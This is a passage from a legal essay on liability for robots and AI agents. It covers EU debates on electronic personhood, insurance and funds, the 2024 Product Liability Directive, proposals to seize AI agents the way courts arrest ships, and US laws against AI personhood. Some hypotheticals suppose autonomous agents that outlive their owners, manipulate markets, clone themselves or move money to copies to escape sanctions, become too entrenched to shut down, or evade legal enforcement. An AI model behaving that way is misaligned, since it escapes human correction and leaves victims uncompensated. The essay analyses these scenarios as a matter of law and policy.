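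American law's treatment of ships partly answers the first half of the dilemma. People always act for a ship, yet in *The China* treating the ship as the wrongdoer changed who got paid. But it did so because the ship was valuable, and a robot has no equivalent source of money unless the law requires one.

Nevejans also feared that giving robots duties would lead to giving them rights. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary. This objection had some force against Delvaux's draft, which mentioned both robots' rights and payments for their services, but less against the final resolution, which mentions only the duty to pay for damage. American law likewise gives a ship duties but almost no rights.

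Her most practical argument, and one that is harder to answer, is that an insurance scheme, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than personhood. On compensation, she agreed with most of Delvaux's list and rejected only its last item, electronic personhood.

In 2018 Nevejans took her case to the Commission, which was preparing its AI strategy. In SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she described the resolution as proposing legal personality for robots, but it only requested a study of the idea. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed the letter. They called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction and sensational press reports for giving people an exaggerated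 idea of what robots could do.

The signatories concluded that robots did not fit existing kinds of legal person. Gizmodo quoted the letter as saying that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's own charter of rights. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reported the objection that a status modelled on companies would imply that human beings stood behind the robot to represent and direct it. American courts have personified ships for two centuries without giving them dignity or citizenship, which weakens the argument about human rights.

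An electronic person could also protect the people who profit from it. The International Tin Council, an organisation through which governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. A company could similarly avoid liability for a risky robot if the law made the robot liable instead and let it hold too little money to compensate victims. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well. The victim would then gain little from the robot's personhood, because the company would be the defendant worth suing.

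### Objections to insurance and funds

Insurance and funds had critics too, most obviously insurers. On the day of the vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade body Insurance Europe said that compulsory insurance works only where there is plenty of data on past claims, a high level of standardisation and enough capacity among insurers to cover the risk. He said that robotics met none of these conditions (EUbusiness, *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report*, 2017). Insurers would have to charge for their uncertainty, and high premiums could keep new products off the market.

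In the warehouse robot example, a €5 million fire costs an average of €50 per robot per year if it happens once in ten years, and €250 if it happens once in two. An insurer without the data to tell which rate is right will probably charge close to the higher figure. This is a good reason to begin compulsory insurance with machines whose accident record is known, and the resolution's phrase "specific categories" leaves room for that. It is a weaker reason to require no insurance at all, because the uncertainty would remain and victims would bear it if the owner could not pay.

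Jeanmart objected that funds create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others share the cost of their mistakes. In the example, the owner of the robot that started the fire paid the same €300 as 9,999 others. If all the damage is to property, the cap protects that owner from paying more. A shipowner in the same position could lose the whole ship. A fund could reduce the problem by charging more for robots with a bad record, or by recovering its payments from whoever was at fault. Recovery would work only if the cap did not also protect the contributor from the fund's claim.

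Nevejans identified another difficulty with any special scheme for "smart" robots. Victims and companies would argue over whether a particular machine was smart enough to be covered, and courts would have to pay for expert evidence before they could consider the accident itself. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots.

### The expert group's alternative

The Commission set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group agreed with Delvaux that existing law could leave some victims without fair compensation, but did not agree that a new legal person might be the answer. In its view, harm caused by autonomous systems "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies".

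They proposed strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, for anyone who operates a technology that puts the public at increased risk, such as an AI-driven robot in a public space. The operator might be the business that uses the robot or the company that continuously updates and supports it, and whichever had more control over the risk would be liable. This rule addresses much of Delvaux's worry about unforeseeable behaviour, because the victim would not need to show that anyone could have foreseen the accident.

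The group also wanted producers to build machines that record their own operation, where practical. If the records were missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume the facts the records should have helped to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. A victim could use a register of robots and funds to find out where to send a claim, and records of this kind to help prove it.

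Insurance and funds had a supporting role in this plan. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory insurance was more suitable when harm was more frequent or severe, and when operators were less able to pay for it themselves. Funds could pay victims who were entitled to compensation but could not collect it. In Delvaux's draft, by contrast, paying into a fund would have reduced what the contributors owed. If the warehouse fire fell under the group's strict liability rule, the operator would owe the full €5 million, an insurer might pay it, and the fund would be needed only if neither could pay.

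### What became of the proposals

By 2020 the Parliament had abandoned electronic persons. In a resolution of 20 October that year, it asked the Commission for a new regulation on liability for AI and stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. Members opposed using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in that insurance.

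They kept the idea of a cap and extended it to injuries. An operator's strict liability would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. If the warehouse robots counted as high-risk, the victims of a €5 million property fire would have been €4 million short, twice the shortfall in the fund example. The cap on injury claims is also hard to reconcile with the Parliament's opposition in 2017 to limiting such claims merely because a machine caused the harm.

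In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of that regulation. The directive would have made it easier to sue people and companies whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. Courts could have ordered them to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused what the system did. The proposal did not provide for electronic persons, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, although the Commission planned to consider later whether strict liability and insurance were needed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

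The other proposal of September 2022 became law as the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so it covers programs that fell outside the 2017 definition of a robot. Manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and their liability can cover defects that arise from later updates or from what the system learns. A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

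This closes only part of the gap that Delvaux described. Someone harmed by a robot that was not defective must still rely on national law. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, so it could cover fire damage to a house but not to a commercial warehouse. It does not cap the manufacturer's liability or require insurance. It does allow member states to run compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who cannot recover because nobody is liable under the directive or the liable company is insolvent.

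## Proposals to arrest an AI as a court arrests a ship, 2020 to 2026

The European proposals assumed that every robot had a maker, owner or operator who could be made to pay. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, start from an AI agent for which nobody can find such a person. They use "agent" to mean a long-running program that remembers past dealings and acts without step-by-step instructions. Earlier writers cited the ship mainly to show that a legal person need not be human. Leibo and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, use it as a model for legal action against such an agent. A court would treat the agent as the defendant, seize its money and "arrest" its software.

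They set aside what an AI really is and ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give it. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate, so an AI agent could be punished without being able to vote. They model the duties on the ship and the rights on New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017. To illustrate the rights, they imagine a community that comes to regard an AI as an ancestor and wants to protect it.

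### An agent that outlives its owner

The argument begins with an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it manipulates a market or disrupts a supply chain, and the victims look for someone to sue. They cannot easily blame a manufacturer either, because the code may have come from volunteers all over the world.

Leibo and colleagues say that maritime law has already dealt with this problem. Ships move, can do immense harm, and often have owners who are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Suing the ship itself gave claimants a defendant they could reach. They argue that suing the agent would do the same, and that a judgment could be enforced against its working capital or its software.

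They also consider a simpler rule, under which every AI must have a human or corporate sponsor who answers for it. They reject it because a sponsor may escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, or may die or disappear. Strict liability, which the EU's expert group recommended in 2019, deals with the argument about foresight but not with the problem of a missing sponsor.

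AI agents whose controllers hide on purpose, or whose control is spread over an anonymous network, are much better examples of a missing sponsor than agents whose owners have died. When people die, their property passes to their estates and then to their heirs, or to the state if there are none. An executor who finds a profitable program among the assets can switch it off, and a claimant may be able to sue the estate.

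The lawsuits brought so far mostly concern AI products sold by known companies, rather than anonymous agents. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) discusses American cases over Tesla's driving software and Character.AI's chatbots, in which the plaintiffs knew which company to sue. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, the parties disagreed about whether the company or the user was responsible for a chatbot's words. These cases show that existing law can reach companies that sell AI products. They are weak evidence about how common anonymous agents are or will become, because a victim who cannot identify anyone to sue has little reason to go to court.

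### Registration, a Roman fund and a licence to operate

A court cannot seize an agent it cannot identify, so Leibo and colleagues would require certain agents to register before they could do business. A registrar might check an agent's code, verify the identity of any human operator and demand a deposit that the agent would forfeit for breaking the rules. The registration certificate would give the agent a legal address and serve as a title to operate that a court could take away.

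For agents with a known owner, they suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, the *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner let a slave use in business, which capped the owner's liability for the slave's dealings. The modern version would be an escrow account or insurance policy to cover damage by the agent. But the Roman cap protected the owner, so copying it would leave victims without full compensation whenever the fund was too small. Chesterman adds that modern legal systems can already create such structures, and that long-discarded laws of slavery are not the best argument for doing so.

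The companies that supply large language models would act as gatekeepers, because few companies can afford to train the best models and many agents depend on those models. Suppliers could refuse service to an agent without valid credentials, consult a list of sanctioned agents and keep records for auditors. Other registered agents would refuse to deal with an offender, which Leibo and colleagues compare to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a person. The system could also let others seize the outlaw's assets without liability.

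These proposals assume that model suppliers will cooperate. But an agent that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, does not need a supplier's permission. It might still have trouble finding a bank or customers, so a registration requirement could keep it out of much of the legal economy. However, the agents that are hardest to trace are also the least likely to have registered, paid a deposit or bought insurance.

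The title to operate is the part of the scheme that most resembles a ship, because it is unique, it is recorded in a known place, and losing it is a penalty. But a city can revoke a taxi licence without treating the taxi as a person, and a legislature could make an agent's licence work the same way.

### What a court would have in its hands

A ship in port is in one place, where a court officer can board it. An AI agent may run on servers in several countries and move between them in minutes, and an order to one hosting company stops only what is on that company's machines. Money in a bank account is easier to freeze than the agent itself, but a court may be unable to move cryptocurrency without the agent's private key.

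Even if the court seizes the software, it may have nothing worth selling. An arrested ship can carry anyone's cargo after it is sold, but a buyer may have no reason to pay for an agent assembled from free code and a rented language model, because they could assemble another. The agent's customers, data and reputation might fetch a price, although the accident behind the lawsuit would have damaged its reputation.

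Unlike a ship, software can also be copied. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind a failed company sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. People find it hard to take on a new identity themselves because their bodies and relationships are difficult to change. The law would have to make it similarly hard for agents.

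They describe two ways to do so. One gives each agent a permanent identity that it cannot transfer, backed by money it stands to lose. Sanctioned operators might be barred from creating new agents, or allowed to create them only on probation. The other defines an agent by its place in a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. A permanent record would show which agent created which, and a copy would inherit its creator's bad reputation. The copy would then struggle to find a supervisor, because supervisors would share the punishment for any harm it did.

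This is a reasonable answer to the worry that punishment would be pointless, at least for agents that need to be registered, but it helps creditors less. A maritime lien stays with one ship, whoever buys it. If an agent has made forty copies of itself, a bad reputation can follow all forty, but the law would still need a rule on whether each copy owes the whole debt, a share of it or nothing.

The most damaging difference is that the agent in this argument has no owner. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner, who wants it back and will often post security to get it. The agent might pay for its own release, but only with money the court could have taken anyway. The ship rule was designed for owners who are hard to reach, and it works partly because they have something to lose.

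Customers who rely on an agent might pay to free it from arrest, or they might beg the court not to arrest it. Leibo and colleagues expect that some agents could become as hard to shut down as a bank that is "too big to fail", for example by directing payments or verifying identities. They see this as a reason to give such an agent legal personhood, so that the state has something to act on. It is also a reason to be careful with arrest, because stopping a payment system could hurt thousands of people with no connection to the claim, whereas holding a ship in port delays its cargo.

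### $200,000 in the account and $14 million of damage

A hypothetical AI agent keeps the books of small businesses. It earns $15,000 a month, spends $10,000 on servers and access to a language model, and has $200,000 in its account. It writes itself a faulty update that destroys its customers' records and causes $14 million in damage. Nobody can find out who launched it, and it has no insurance.

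The $10 million ship covered most of its loss, but the agent would cover little of a loss of the same size. If the court empties the agent's account, the victims receive $200,000, or about 1.4 cents for each dollar they lost. Selling the agent for five years' profit would add $300,000 and bring the total to 3.6 cents on the dollar, but a buyer probably wouldn't pay that much for a bookkeeper that has just destroyed its clients' books. The court could instead let the agent keep working and hand over its profit of $60,000 a year, but paying the debt would then take more than 230 years.

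The agent could send $150,000 to a copy of itself before the court acts. The victims would then find $50,000 in the account and have to trace the rest.

With insurance, the bookkeeping agent's victims would instead receive the full $14 million. If one such agent in 10,000 causes a loss that large each year, cover costs about $1,400 per agent per year before the insurer's expenses and profit, which the agent could easily afford. A registrar could require the policy and cancel the agent's title if the cover lapsed. The insurer would pay the same amount whether or not the law called the agent a person.

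Chesterman reaches a similar conclusion about a self-driving car with legal personhood. Its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He fears that personhood would reverse accountability by shielding the people who build autonomous systems. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. Leibo and colleagues' scheme includes much of this, and they disagree with him mainly over whether the agent itself should ever owe the money.

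Besides compensation, they want sanctions to deter other agents, remove faulty ones and correct those that can learn from punishment. Seizing $200,000 may serve these purposes better than it serves compensation. They cite the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI with property can be deterred because it has something to lose. An agent built to keep itself running might well respond to the threat of losing its server money. But that depends on how the agent works, which cannot be learned from the history of ships. A ship makes no decisions, so the threat of arrest works on its owner and crew. Chesterman also warns that legal sanctions depend on a state able to enforce them, and that an AI far more capable than people might evade them altogether.

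### Seizure without personhood

Alexander and colleagues deny that suing a thing makes it a person. They describe jurisdiction in rem as a device that lets a claimant obtain relief when the defendant is unknown or out of reach. Their examples include *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". In such cases, the court decides who may have the goods without treating the goods as wrongdoers.

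This extends the procedural theory of the ship to all kinds of property. The theory fits wine better than it fits American ships, which can be liable even when their owners are not, as in *The China*. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, still counts ships and corporations among the few things that American law recognises as persons. Two recent articles on legal personhood therefore disagree about whether a ship is a legal person.

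A further reason for Alexander and colleagues to resist the ship as a precedent is that they reject legal statuses that mix person and thing. They would leave today's AI systems as objects, but tentatively favour giving some future, very human-like systems the kind of legal recognition human beings have, with basic rights that the state could not withdraw. Their main warning is slavery, which treated human beings as property while also punishing them as persons. This is a serious objection to borrowing the *peculium*, but it has less force against the ship, which American courts have treated as both property and wrongdoer since the nineteenth century without comparable trouble.

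Their account helps the practical case for seizure. If suits in rem exist for defendants who are unknown or out of reach, an agent whose owner nobody can identify is a natural candidate, and a legislature could authorise the seizure without making the agent a person. American law already allows something similar under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999, which lets a trademark owner who cannot find or sue the holder of an infringing domain name sue the name itself. The suit takes place where the registrar or registry is located, which settles where to sue an intangible thing. The court can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages.

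A statute on AI agents could follow the same pattern by letting a court freeze an agent's account, suspend its registration and order hosting companies to stop running it. To pay victims, the statute could also create a charge on the agent's assets that would survive a transfer to a new owner, as a maritime lien does. Even if the legislature called the agent a person, it would still have to decide which accidents create the charge, how the charge ranks against other debts and whether it extends to copies of the agent.

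Authorities can also seize a program's equipment under ordinary police powers, without treating the program as a person. A shopping program in an art installation, with $100 a week to spend, bought ecstasy pills and a passport on the dark web. The Swiss authorities seized the installation in 2015, and headlines described this as the arrest of a robot.

### Laws against AI personhood

American courts are unlikely to make an AI a legal person on their own initiative. When deciding whether an artificial body is a person, they have most often looked for a statute that makes it one. They have also asked whether it can sue and be sued, but that test is circular because personhood is supposed to confer that ability. The decision therefore falls mainly to legislatures, two of which have made it in advance.

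Idaho acted first, with a 2022 law stating that AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for anything on a longer list, which also includes AI. Liebman finds that the sponsors used misleading examples to make the laws seem urgent. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of a tree that owned itself, an orangutan with legal rights and a robot brothel whose machines might gain workers' rights, and Liebman shows that she misdescribed all three.

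Whether these laws would forbid a ship-like status for AI depends on what "personhood" means. Gray defines a person as anything with legal rights or duties. An agent that owed damages in its own name would meet that definition, so both laws would forbid the status. On Kurki's theory, personhood is a cluster of rights, duties and powers, and no single one of them is enough. An agent that could only be sued might not be a person, in which case the laws would not forbid that status.

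A statute like the one on domain names would probably be safe on either reading, because it would treat the agent as property and give it no duties. Drafters in Idaho or Utah who wanted a lien on AI agents would do well to describe it as a charge on assets and avoid the language of *The China*. Idaho's wording also covers ships, as inanimate objects, but admiralty is federal law, and a state cannot abolish the federal maritime lien.

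In 2023, North Dakota considered a bill that would have denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails". That phrase mentions only rights, while a ship's legal status consists almost entirely of duties. The legislature removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

People can still form a company and let an AI run it, since the Idaho and Utah laws do not affect corporate personhood. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of companies operated through AI. Chesterman also accepts that companies could be created for AI systems, so long as any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules of company law. A court can lift such a limit when people use a company to commit fraud or injustice. If the bookkeeping agent belonged to such a company, the agent's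 victims could sue the company, recover the same $200,000, and ask the court to make the people behind the company pay the rest.
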